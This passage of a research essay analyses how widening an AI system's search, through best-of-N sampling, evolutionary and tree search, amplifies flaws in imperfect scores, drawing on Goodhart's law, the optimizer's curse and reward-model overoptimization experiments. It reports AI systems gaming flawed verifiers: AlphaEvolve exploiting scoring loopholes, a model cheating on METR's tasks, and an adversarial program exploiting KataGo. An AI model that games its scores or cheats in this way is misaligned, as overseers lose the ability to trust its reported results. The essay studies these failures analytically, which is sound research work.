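Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores make the repetition look worse than it is. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a style, which raises their similarity score even if their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, between 20 and 32 percent scored above 0.8, compared with 61.2 percent of all pairs in one of the tests by Jiang and colleagues. So the repetition is real, but a score of 0.8 does not mean that two answers contain the same idea.

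Counting ideas directly is more informative. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor for time, collected 50 answers from each, and had a language model label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of them. Some answers listed several metaphors, but 617 gave just one. Among those 617, the effective number of ideas, meaning the number of equally common ideas that would give the same spread, was 1.86. For comparison, each teenage handball player named 2.3 options on average.

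However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested, and neither team had a usable sample of human answers for comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity and might do so as often as the models do. These results are good evidence that the number of samples overstates the breadth of a model's search, but not that models have fewer ideas than people.

*Verbalized Sampling* traces much of the sameness in AI answers to the human ratings used in training, because raters tend to prefer familiar text. It proposes asking a model for several answers at once, with a probability for each. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities.

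Asking for probabilities may not add much to a plain request for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two on simple questions with many possible answers. With a plain request, OpenAI's GPT-4o covered about 48 percent of the possible answers in a list of up to 10, 93 percent in a list of up to 100, and 94 percent in a list of up to 1,000. When the request also asked for probabilities, it covered 47, 87 and 92 percent. A model writing a list can take account of what it has already written, so a delegate that lists its options is likely to produce more distinct options than one that answers the same question separately each time.

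Asking for originality has a more doubtful effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés or the obvious choice, the most common idea fell from 48 percent of classifiable answers to about 35 percent. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to about 4, and this increase was not statistically significant.

Solutions to hard mathematics problems may vary more. Astra resolved three of the Erdős conjectures more than once, producing 12 solutions in total. Adamczewski and Bloom's initial impression was that these used seven different arguments.

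### How models explore

Repeated sampling is a poor test of exploration because the model can't use the result of one sample in the next, whereas in a game it can build on earlier results. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) compared four language models with records from 29,493 human players of Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements in pairs to make new ones. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of 259,560 combinations produce anything. In 500 attempts, people discovered 42 elements on average. GPT-4o discovered 35, two versions of Meta's Llama discovered 25 and 9, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 discovered 177.

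The models also explored differently from people. People favoured elements that seemed likely to lead to many others. "Human", for example, leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to just one. GPT-4o and the Llama models gave this almost no weight and mostly chose elements they had rarely used. Trying more candidates doesn't help much if the system chooses them poorly. Making the larger models' choices more random led them to try more new pairs, but most of those pairs produced nothing.

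Other experiments also had mixed results. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) used games in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. Models that reasoned before answering explored as purposefully as people when the payoffs stayed the same, but not when they kept changing. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), models did consistently worse than simple search programs given the same number of tries. In one task, the models searched for the highest point on a hidden landscape, but they often settled early on a minor peak and spent most of their remaining tries next to it. Nutt's managers similarly settled early on ready-made ideas.

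The detailed analysis in *Failing to Explore* covers only a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the models tested on Little Alchemy date from 2024. One of those, o1, already found four times as many elements as the average person. The best systems of late 2026 may well explore better than GPT-4o did.

### The size of the difference

One person thinking unaided usually considers about three options. Set against that number, the kinds of AI system differ from each other enormously:

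| Kind of system | Candidates for one decision | Relative to three options |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot giving a single answer | 1 | A third |
| Repeated attempts at open mathematical problems | 1 to 6 | A third to twice as many |
| Parallel agents in Anthropic's experiment | 9 agents, each able to try several ideas | At least 3 times |
| Tree search in chess | About 30 moves, with millions of positions behind them | About 10 times, counting moves |
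| Evolutionary search over programs | Thousands to about a million | Hundreds to 300,000 times |
| Repeated sampling with a cheap verifier | Up to 10,000 or a million | Up to 3,000 or 300,000 times |

The claim that AI searches far more widely than a person therefore holds for the last two rows, and for tree search if positions count as candidates. It is false for a single answer, and for costly research problems it depends on how one counts the ideas within an attempt. It also depends on which person the AI is compared with. The analysts who tested 7,846 trading rules compared more candidates than most of these systems do, and a search over a million programs is only about 130 times larger than theirs.

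The housing office's search takes little compute. If it takes one second to simulate a procedure on last year's applications, a hundred processors can check a million procedures in under three hours, though the procedures might not differ much. A language model given the same request a million times would probably keep producing templates and reordered queues, and might hardly ever produce an empty message. An evolutionary search could reach the empty message more easily, by shortening replies in small steps. A slightly shorter reply takes less time to write, so more replies go out within two days, the procedure scores higher, and the next candidates start from it.

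## What choosing from more candidates does to the result

However widely a delegate searches, it chooses one candidate. According to steps 3 and 4 of the argument, choosing from more candidates makes selection stronger, which favours extreme solutions where the objective has gaps. Much of this can be tested mathematically. Step 3 holds up, although selection strengthens far more slowly than the number of candidates grows. Step 4 depends on the kind of error in the score, and for some kinds a wider search gives the principal a better result.

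### Bits and odds

Selection is often measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the remaining possibilities. Two bits single out one of four equally likely candidates, and singling out one of N takes log₂ N bits. The clerk's choice among three procedures takes about 1.6 bits, and the machine's choice among a million takes about 20. So the machine compares over 300,000 times as many candidates as the clerk but applies only about 13 times as many bits. Bits may also help with the separate question of how much of a result came from the search.

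Each extra bit doubles the most that selection can do for a given kind of outcome. Let p be the chance that a single candidate is an empty message, and suppose a delegate draws N candidates independently. Each draw has a chance of 1 − p of being something else, so the chance that all N are something else is (1 − p)^N. The chance that the pool contains at least one empty message is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ Np.

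The inequality holds because Np is the sum of the chances for the N draws, so it counts a pool with two empty messages twice. A delegate can choose an empty message only if the pool contains one, so no method of choosing can make an empty message more than N times as likely as it is in a single draw.

Suppose each candidate a delegate comes up with has a one-in-a-million chance of being an empty message, and empty messages get a perfect score. If the delegate considers three candidates, the chance of choosing an empty message is less than three in a million. With a million candidates, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one is empty, and it would then win or tie.

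Evolutionary search can exceed the N-fold bound, because each round changes what the next is likely to produce. Suppose a search runs for 20 rounds and keeps the best of ten variants each time. Compared with 20 random changes in a row, each round can make a given kind of outcome up to ten times as likely, and these factors multiply. In principle, the search could make that outcome 10²⁰ times as likely (about 66 bits) after examining only 200 candidates, while a single choice among 200 independent candidates could make it at most 200 times as likely (under eight bits). Most searches will stay far below this ceiling, but N can still badly understate the selection pressure of an evolutionary search.

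### How far the best score climbs

The N-fold bound ignores the scores. To see how high the winning score is likely to be, suppose that scores follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of candidates then score between −1 and 1. The highest of N scores equals x when one candidate scores x and the other N − 1 score less. Averaging over all values of x gives the expected maximum:

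E[max] = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx.

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a single candidate scores below x. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general formula, which also covers the second-highest score and every lower rank. The integral has no simple solution for large N, but a computer can evaluate it. The expected maximum is 0.85 for three candidates, 1.54 for ten and about 4.86 for a million. Readers can check these values in a spreadsheet with an approximation from Chen and Tyler (1999), Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/N)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. It gives 1.54 for ten and 4.84 for a million.

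Going from three candidates to ten raises the best score by about 0.7. Going from ten to a million raises it by only another 3.3, to about 4.86. But a single candidate has about a 1 in 1.7 million chance of beating 4.86, so a wide search returns a very unusual candidate even though the best score rises slowly.

All this assumes that the candidates are independent, and the answers of a language model often aren't. Suppose every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ. Each score then behaves like the sum of two parts:

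score = √ρ × (a part that all candidates share) + √(1 − ρ) × (a part of its own).

The shared part raises or lowers every candidate equally, so it can't help anyone choose between them. Only the second part does, and the expected maximum shrinks by the factor √(1 − ρ). For a correlation of 0.9 this factor is about 0.316, and a million candidates reach

0.316 × 4.86 ≈ 1.54,

which is the same as ten independent ones. If the machine's million procedures are all variations on one template, its search may select little more strongly than a clerk who has asked a few colleagues.

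The formula uses the correlation between scores, so the text similarities that Jiang and colleagues measured can't be put into it directly. It also assumes that every pair of candidates is equally correlated. A pool of 999,999 similar templates and one empty message doesn't fit that assumption, because the empty message can win however alike the templates are. Correlation limits how much a search can raise the score among ordinary candidates, but it does much less to prevent a rare candidate of a different kind from winning.

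### Better results and bigger disappointments

So far the score has been the only thing that counts. Now let each candidate have a true value to the principal, and let

score = true value + error.

Suppose that each candidate's score is its true value plus an error, and that the two are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of N scores is on average √2 times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. That average is 1.20 for three candidates and 6.88 for a million. Value and error have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of the winning score. Going from three candidates to a million therefore raises both the winner's expected true value and its expected error from 0.60 to 3.44.

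A director who took these scores at face value would be much more disappointed by the machine's choice than by the clerk's, since she would expect 6.88 and get 3.44. She would still be much better off with the machine's choice. In this model, a wider search never leaves her worse off, although only half of its apparent benefit is real.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this kind of disappointment and showed that the option with the highest estimate will, on average, fall short of that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Its simplest example, quoted in the forum article *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth zero and estimates with standard normal errors. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, and all of that is disappointment because the option is worth zero. The effect shrinks when the options differ in value, because an option that is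 clearly the best doesn't need a lucky error to win. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that the effect shrinks when they corrected some of the paper's figures.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate towards what options of that kind are usually worth, and to adjust unreliable estimates more. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that its author's paper, published the year after Smith and Winkler's, offered similar solutions based on hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method uses the whole set of options to judge how far each estimate should move. In the example with equal amounts of value and error, the adjustment halves every score. That removes the disappointment but doesn't change the winner, because the scores stay in the same order.

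A wider search can make the result worse when some estimates are less reliable than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with five actions that are each worth $10, with estimates that are typically off by $2, and five that each lose $20, with estimates that are typically off by $100. Someone who compares one action of each kind will pick the bad one about 38 percent of the time. Someone who compares all ten will pick a bad one about 90 percent of the time, because any of the five unreliable estimates could come out very high. A chooser who knew how unreliable the estimates were would discount the less reliable ones and take the $10, but the article warns that a powerful search would then find any mistakes in the discounting.

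### Errors with heavy tails

In the model where a wider search helps, very large errors are as rare as very large true values. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when very large errors are more common. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is large, usually one of them is enormous and the other is ordinary.

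Kwa and colleagues studied how the average true value of candidates scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the error in the score is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, this average falls back to the average of all candidates. If the error instead has a very light tail, as a normal distribution does, and true value has no upper limit, this average rises without limit. The same results apply to a delegate who accepts any candidate that meets a high standard.

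To see the difference for a given N, replace the normal errors with errors from a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. This is also a bell-shaped curve, but it is somewhat wider and has much heavier tails. The winner's expected true value is then:

| Candidates | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.35 |
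| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.03 |

If the score's errors are heavy-tailed, the best number of candidates is around 20. The clerk would lose little by using such a score, because none of her three candidates is likely to have an enormous error. The machine would do hardly better than picking at random, even though its winner would score about 140 on average.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes the same reversal as a negative correlation between measure and goal among the highest scores. In the heavy-tailed example, candidates that score 3 are worth about 1 on average, while those that score 50 are worth 0.08. The damage comes from choosing the highest score without checking whether it is believable. A director who knew these values would distrust a score of 50 and might choose the candidate that scored 3.

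A heavy tail can also help, depending on whether value or error has the heavier one. If true value has the heavy tail and the errors are normal, the figures for value and error swap, and the machine's pick is worth about 140 with an average error of 0.03. Searches for inventions or proofs may be more like this, since a few candidates can be worth far more than all the rest.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are verifiers trained on human judgements of AI answers. They used each to score 30,000 random strings of text fragments, and used one to score another 16,000 texts from a chatbot. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, with one ambiguous case. However, the two verifiers were fairly small, and random samples provide little information about the far end of a distribution. When they searched directly for texts that one of the verifiers would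 overrate, they still didn't find scores high enough to suggest a heavy tail. On this evidence, heavy tails are possible but a doubtful explanation for the failures of present verifiers.

Several teams, including Yu, Wu and Block (2026) in *From Curiosity to Caution*, have found that results get worse as N grows. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the verifier's errors aren't independent of true value. In one of their examples, the verifier scores very good and very bad candidates exactly but makes large errors on mediocre ones. The errors are normally distributed and average zero at every level of true value. Yet at high thresholds nearly all the winners are mediocre candidates with lucky errors, because only mediocre candidates are scored with any error. (Kwa and colleagues say that the winners' average value tends to 0. It tends to 1, the top of the mediocre range, but their point stands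 because the average never rises above that.) Light-tailed errors therefore make a wide search safe only if they are also independent of true value, which in practice they often won't be.

### When the measure stops working at the extremes

The empty reply results from a change in the relation between the director's score and what she cares about, and doesn't depend on heavy-tailed errors. The score is a percentage, so it can't go above 100 and its errors can't be enormous.

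Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect:

- In a regressional effect, choosing by a measure also selects for the noise in it, as in the optimizer's curse.
- In an extremal effect, the choice reaches a region where the usual relation between measure and goal no longer holds.
- In a causal effect, someone acts on the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) suggests that longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are longer, so making answers longer need not improve them.
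- In an adversarial effect, another party with its own goal exploits the measure, as the cobra breeders did.

Only regressional and extremal effects follow from selection alone, so they matter most for the breadth of a search. Regressional effects occur whenever a measure is imperfect. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether Goodhart's law was originally about them, which seems fair. In the simple normal model, the measure exaggerates the chosen candidate's value but is still worth following. But the argument from the scale of search applies only if a principal should stop following the measure at some point.

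Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways extremal effects can arise. Someone may have fitted a simple rule to ordinary cases, such as a straight line to a slight curve, and the rule becomes increasingly wrong further from those cases. Or the relation itself may change at some point, as when the wind blows too hard for a gauge to measure properly.

As an example of a sudden change, suppose a candidate's true value equals its score up to 4, but is the score minus 10 above that. If scores are standard normal, only about one candidate in 32,000 scores above 4. The clerk's best of three is worth 0.85 on average, and the best of 1,000 is worth about 2.9. The best of a million almost certainly scores above 4 and is worth about −5.1, which is worse for the principal than picking at random.

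Someone who tested this measure on 100 candidates would have a 99.7 percent chance of finding it perfect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) similarly describes extremal effects as harder to anticipate than regressional ones, and compares the difference to that between interpolation (estimating within the range of the data) and extrapolation (estimating beyond it). A director can estimate ordinary noise from ordinary procedures and allow for it, but she can learn much less from them about what happens at scores that no ordinary procedure reaches.

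Scarce resources can produce an extremal effect without any sudden change. Suppose that quick replies and helpful ones both take staff time, so that

speed² + helpfulness² ≤ 25.

Speed and helpfulness may well go together among ordinary offices, because a well-run office is better at both. But the fastest possible procedure, with a speed of 5, has a helpfulness of 0. This is a calculable example of Yudkowsky's point about extreme solutions. A search that stops at a speed of 4 could still find a procedure with a helpfulness of 3, although the score does not favor more helpful procedures at that speed.

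Extremal effects therefore support step 4, but only when the search can find candidates for which the objective's usual relation to the goal no longer holds. For AlphaGo, that relation held however far it searched.

### How many candidates are too many

The last calculation applies to tasks where each answer is either right or wrong. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-N as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of correct answers are normally distributed with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of wrong answers with mean μw and standard deviation σw. Correct answers score higher on average, but wrong answers' scores vary more.

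For large n, the highest of n normal scores lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average. The best wrong answer therefore catches up with the best correct one when

μc + σc√(2 ln n) = μw + σw√(2 ln n).

Collecting the terms with the square root on one side gives

√(2 ln n) = (μc − μw) / (σw − σc),

and solving for n gives the turnover point

n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) ).

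If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.25, the square root equals 4 and n* is e⁸, or about 3,000. A clerk with three ideas stays far below that number and a machine with a million candidates goes far past it, so the same verifier can be a good guide for the clerk and a bad one for the machine.

Yano and colleagues describe n* as an approximate crossover, not the exact best number of candidates, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose that half of all answers are correct and that the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25. A random pick is right 50 percent of the time, the best of three about 66 percent, the best of 20 about 75 percent, the best of 200 about 72 percent, the best of 2,000 about 65 percent and the best of a million about 33 percent. In this example accuracy starts to fall long before n*, but it falls slowly, and the search becomes worse than a random pick only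 with far more than 3,000 candidates.

If the scores of correct answers vary more than those of wrong ones, accuracy instead approaches 100 percent as n grows, even if wrong answers score higher on average. In that case, accuracy may fall at first. Yano and colleagues also show that heavy-tailed scores do no harm as long as correct answers dominate among the very highest scores.

The dangerous combination, in which correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more, seems to be common. Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score answers to mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of problem and language model. In one tally of these cases, about 71 percent showed this combination. It makes an eventual decline likely if the scores are roughly normal, but it doesn't show how soon that would happen.

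The formula gives very different values of n* for different verifiers. With the average figures for one reward model on school mathematics problems, n* is about 20. For another, on harder problems, the two standard deviations are so close that n* exceeds 10³⁰, which no search will ever reach. These figures are rough, because they pool many problems and the real scores are often lopsided. They suggest that no single number of candidates separates safe searches from dangerous ones. For some verifiers even a very wide search stays well below n*, while for others a clerk who collects suggestions from a few colleagues could reach it.

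## Experiments in which the search is widened

Researchers test whether a wider search helps or harms with real verifiers by keeping the verifier fixed, raising the number of candidates, and judging the chosen answers by a more reliable standard, such as an answer key. Quality often rises and then falls, but it can peak at 32 candidates or fewer, or still be rising at 8,192. With an exact verifier, adding candidates keeps helping.

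### Scores that stop helping

In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI tried best-of-N on school mathematics problems. A language model wrote 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems. The researchers marked each solution by its final answer and trained a verifier to predict which were right. The verifier then chose among 100 candidate solutions to each new problem. With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) did slightly better than one with 175 billion that answered only once.

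Accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates per problem, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a longer search was more likely to find wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Letting several high-scoring solutions vote on the final answer helped, because one wrong solution with an unusually high score can rank first but can't win a vote alone. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 candidates and about 30 with 3,200.

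Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key, unlike school mathematics problems, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its judgements. The small models then chose among up to 60,000 answers, and the large model rated their choices. As the number of answers grew, the small models gave their choices ever higher scores, while the large model's ratings levelled off or fell. The larger of the small models were less prone to this.

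Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to these ratings. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it measures how far selection has moved the chosen answers from what the model ordinarily writes. For best-of-N it is

ln N − (N − 1)/N.

If d is the square root of this number, the improvement over a single answer is

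d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the verifier. The improvement is greatest at d = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that value. Because d grows very slowly with N, the decline is long and gentle. Suppose a verifier works best at N = 100, where d is about 1.9. A choice among three candidates then gives 57 percent of the largest possible improvement, and a choice among 60,000 gives 56 percent. A choice among a million would give 22 percent, and the improvement would disappear only at about 5 million.

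So in this example a machine with a million candidates does worse than a clerk with three, but better than no selection. The figure for a million is well outside the range that Gao and colleagues tested, and their judge was itself a model that could make mistakes.

In 2025 Hadi Khalaf and colleagues argued that the rise and fall in true quality inevitably results from how best-of-N and a broad class of similar methods select answers. As N grows, these methods increasingly favor the highest scores. If true quality improves with the score up to some point and then declines, the winner's average quality can have only one peak. Khalaf and colleagues also proposed a way to set N close to that peak and tested it on mathematics, reasoning and human preferences. Their method requires some problems where the true quality of the answers is known, so the principal has to check the score against a better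 measure before she can tell how widely to search.

### How soon the fall comes

As the search widens, accuracy can fall steeply if the verifier is small. Yu and colleagues had a Llama model with 3 billion parameters write up to 512 answers per problem and chose among them with a small reward model. On Cobbe and colleagues' school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from a peak of 79.3 percent to 71.5 percent with 512 answers. It fell from 11.5 to 8.5 percent on harder mathematics and from 17.3 to 1.7 percent on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

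In one of the problems, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, Raymond does half as much as Sarah, and David does a quarter as much as Sarah. The difference between Raymond and David is therefore 100 pounds. An answer that the reward model ranked near the top of 1,000 gave 50 pounds, after a long explanation in numbered steps. It had calculated Raymond's laundry by halving David's instead of Sarah's. The final number was also not in the required format.

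Many of the overrated answers ignored the format in this way. The reward model had learned what people tend to like in an answer, such as detail and visible working, and gave too little weight to this instruction. The housing director's score had a similar gap, because it counted replies and ignored their content. Some of the lost accuracy probably came from correct answers in the wrong format. When Yu and colleagues marked down answers that looked unfamiliar, accuracy on the school problems fell only 1.5 points from its peak.

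Larger verifiers gave a much more encouraging result in the experiments of Yano and colleagues, who had 10,000 answers for each problem. For every N, they repeatedly drew that many answers from the 10,000 and let a reward model choose. They also looked separately at the problems on which a wider search eventually did harm. For four of their reward models, the share of correct choices was:

| Reward model | All problems, N = 32 | All problems, N = 8,192 | Problems with a fall, at the peak | Problems with a fall, N = 8,192 |
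|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 32.6% | 37.3% | 16.3% (N = 256) | 3.7% |
| Skywork, 4 billion | 33.1% | 37.5% | 26.1% (N = 512) | 17.9% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 33.5% | 39.5% | 16.2% (N = 256) | 4.9% |
| Allen Institute, 8 billion | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% (N = 32 or fewer) | 5.7% |

Over all problems, accuracy was still rising at 8,192 candidates with each of the four, but searching 256 times as widely raised it by only three to six percentage points. The scores of wrong answers are more variable, which usually means that accuracy will eventually decline. Either that decline mostly comes after 8,192 candidates, or gains on other problems outweigh it.

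The last two columns exaggerate the danger because Yano and colleagues chose problems on which accuracy fell. The size of the pool adds to the exaggeration. When someone draws 8,192 answers from 10,000, the highest-scoring answer in the pool will usually be among them, so accuracy on a problem at that N depends largely on whether that one answer is right. A fresh pool of 10,000 answers might show a fall on a somewhat different set of problems.

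In about 11 percent of cases, wrong answers scored higher on average than right ones. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, picking the higher-scoring of even two candidates in those cases is worse than picking at random. A clerk who trusted such a score would be misled when comparing only two candidates, so a few of these failures have little to do with the breadth of the search.

Yu and colleagues found that accuracy had fallen by N = 512, while overall accuracy in Yano and colleagues' table was still rising at N = 8,192. The quality of the verifiers may explain much of this difference. Two reward models that did badly for Yu and colleagues were smaller members of the same Skywork series, with 0.6 billion and about 1 billion parameters, which fits what Gao and colleagues found about size. But the two teams also used different language models and different problems, and a fifth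 reward model in Yano and colleagues' tests, RAMO, showed the fall particularly often despite having 8 billion parameters.

Best-of-N can still be a good method. An earlier theoretical analysis called it suboptimal and recommended a more complicated method, but best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly did better in practice. Sriraman and Block (2026) offer an explanation in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They measure success by win rate, which is how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary one, and the verifier's error by how often it misjudges a pair of ordinary answers. They prove that, by these measures, best-of-N is optimal if N is tuned properly, but that too large an N still leads to bad choices.

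A simple case shows why both can be true. Suppose a verifier ranks answers correctly, except that it gives its highest scores to the worst one in 1,000. It misjudges only about 0.2 percent of randomly drawn pairs. If it picks the top-scoring answer from three, that answer beats a randomly drawn one about 75 percent of the time. The figure rises to about 94 percent when it picks from 31, then falls to about 37 percent from 1,000 and almost zero from a million.

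### Tests that an answer passes or fails

Programmers usually check code with tests that it either passes or fails. A search that uses such tests can stop at the first program that passes, since any later program that passed would look equally good. A wider search of this kind therefore behaves differently from one that keeps looking for a higher score.

Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan studied the effect of repeated attempts in 2024, using two collections of short programming tasks. Each task came with an ordinary set of tests and a much more thorough one. Language models wrote programs until one passed the ordinary tests, and the researchers then ran the thorough tests on it. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the ordinary tests but were wrong, so a weak model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one.

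The result follows from the verifier's two error rates. Let s be the share of a model's answers that are right, T the chance that the verifier passes a right answer, and F the chance that it passes a wrong one. If the search runs until something passes, the chance that the final answer is right is

sT / (sT + (1 − s)F).

The formula does not depend on N. Suppose T is 95 percent and F is 5 percent. A model that is right half the time reaches 95 percent accuracy, while one that is right a tenth of the time reaches 68 percent. The weaker model needs about seven attempts on average to find an answer that passes, and allowing it a million attempts would not raise its accuracy above 68 percent.

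The formula is a special case of a result in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025), which expresses the verifier's quality as T − F. If T equals F, the verifier passes right and wrong answers equally often, and the search gains nothing. The paper also reports that experiments with models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families agree with its theory.

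With a pass-or-fail test, results on a single problem level off rather than fall as attempts increase. Across many problems, more attempts can still do harm if a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Programs for easy problems tend to pass early, so the problems left after many attempts are mostly hard, and a program that finally passes on one of them is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues estimated that under realistic assumptions the best number of attempts can be below ten.

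Suppose, for example, that half the tasks are easy and half are hard. On an easy task, each attempt has a 50 percent chance of being right and a 1 percent chance of being wrong but passing. On a hard task, these chances are 0.1 percent and 1 percent. A right program earns one point, a wrong one loses a point, and returning no program earns zero. The best limit is six attempts, averaging 0.45 points per task. With a limit of 1,000 attempts, the average drops to 0.07, because nearly every hard task produces a passing program, and ten out of eleven of those programs are wrong.

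A machine limited to six attempts would return most of the hard tasks unsolved, as human delegates routinely do. After a few failed attempts, a clerk will usually go back to the director, who may then notice that the task needs a different approach. A program that can make another 994 attempts does not need to go back to the director at that point.

If the housing director accepted the first procedure that met a 90 percent target, she would also face a plateau. The result would depend on how common empty messages were among the procedures that passed, not on N, the number of procedures the machine could try. If the search ranked the passing procedures by speed, N would matter again.

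### Exact verifiers

An exact verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so F is zero. Formal proof is the clearest example. Once a computer has checked every step of a proof, the problem stays solved, so generating more candidates cannot reduce the number of solved problems.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model for writing formal proofs that DeepSeek released in 2025, solved 82.4 percent of the problems in a collection called miniF2F with 32 attempts at each, and 88.9 percent with 8,192 attempts at each. The search is widened in the same way as in Yano and colleagues' table, and the gain of 6.5 points is only slightly larger than their best. But no group of problems fell from 16 to 4 percent, as one did in their table.

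A proof can pass an exact check and still not prove the theorem somebody wanted, because a person or a model first has to translate the question into formal language and may leave something out. In late 2025 an AI system called Aristotle correctly proved a formal version of a problem by Erdős, but that version turned out to be easier than a stricter one that mathematicians also wanted to settle.

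DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches widely for programs that construct mathematical objects, such as arrangements of points, whose quality a computer can measure nearly exactly. DeepMind reported in May 2025 that, on over 50 open problems, the system matched the best known construction in about three quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth. In November, the mathematicians Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner reported that, on 67 problems, it again found the best known answer in most cases and a better one in several.

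AlphaEvolve can write programs that themselves search for constructions, each with a fixed time to find the best one it can. One call to the language model can then lead a computer to examine an enormous number of constructions, so the number of programs understates the breadth of the search.

Georgiev and colleagues also reported that the system sometimes found loopholes in the scoring. In some problems, a condition such as a function being positive had to hold everywhere, but the verifier tested it only at a finite number of points. The search could then return functions that passed the test but violated the condition between those points. Other loopholes arose because the verifier relied partly on a cheap, unreliable language model. The team concluded that such work needs carefully designed scoring.

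These mathematicians were experts in their subject and still wrote checks with gaps, so expertise does not reliably protect the principal. But they noticed the loopholes and could repair them, because they knew exactly what a valid construction was. The housing director knows what a helpful reply looks like, but may find it much harder to write a program that recognizes one.

Go has an exact verifier too, since the rules determine who has won. DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, welcomed the surprise of move 37 and has presented it ever since as a sign that a machine can add to what people know about Go.

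But AlphaGo's estimates of who was winning were far from exact. In the fourth game of the same match, Lee Sedol played a move to which the program had given a very low probability. AlphaGo kept rating its position as good for several moves after it had gone wrong, and it lost. The same search method had produced a brilliant, surprising move only days earlier. The rules of Go exposed AlphaGo's mistake straight away, whereas in the best-of-N experiments the flawed score determined the final choice.

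Later programs still have such weaknesses. In work published in 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It led KataGo into positions that ordinary opponents rarely reach, where KataGo's estimates were badly wrong. A wider search reduced the harm from these errors, but KataGo still lost most of these games when it examined ten million positions per move.

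### Agents and people under the same score

Best-of-N experiments change only N, the number of candidates compared. It is much harder to count the candidates that an AI agent compares during a long task, because the agent runs programs, reads the results and revises its plan. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026, METR reported that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

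The same attempts were marked in two ways. Depending on which attempts count as successes, the system appears able to do either a long day's work or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR does not regard either figure as robust, but a difference of more than 20 times leaves little doubt that the gap between passing a test and succeeding at the task matters outside school mathematics.

METR's result doesn't show that breadth caused the gap. METR did not vary how many options the model considered, and a model can cheat with the first idea it has. A person who saw the same shortcut might reject it out of honesty or fear of being caught. Habits from training or a lack of norms could therefore explain the result as well as a wide search could.

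None of the best-of-N experiments asked human delegates to optimize the same flawed score. Choosing among three answers from a language model is a poor substitute for the clerk's search, because it matches the number of options she considers but not the distribution she draws them from. The experiments do show that widening the search can by itself make a useful verifier harmful, since the language model and the score stay the same throughout.

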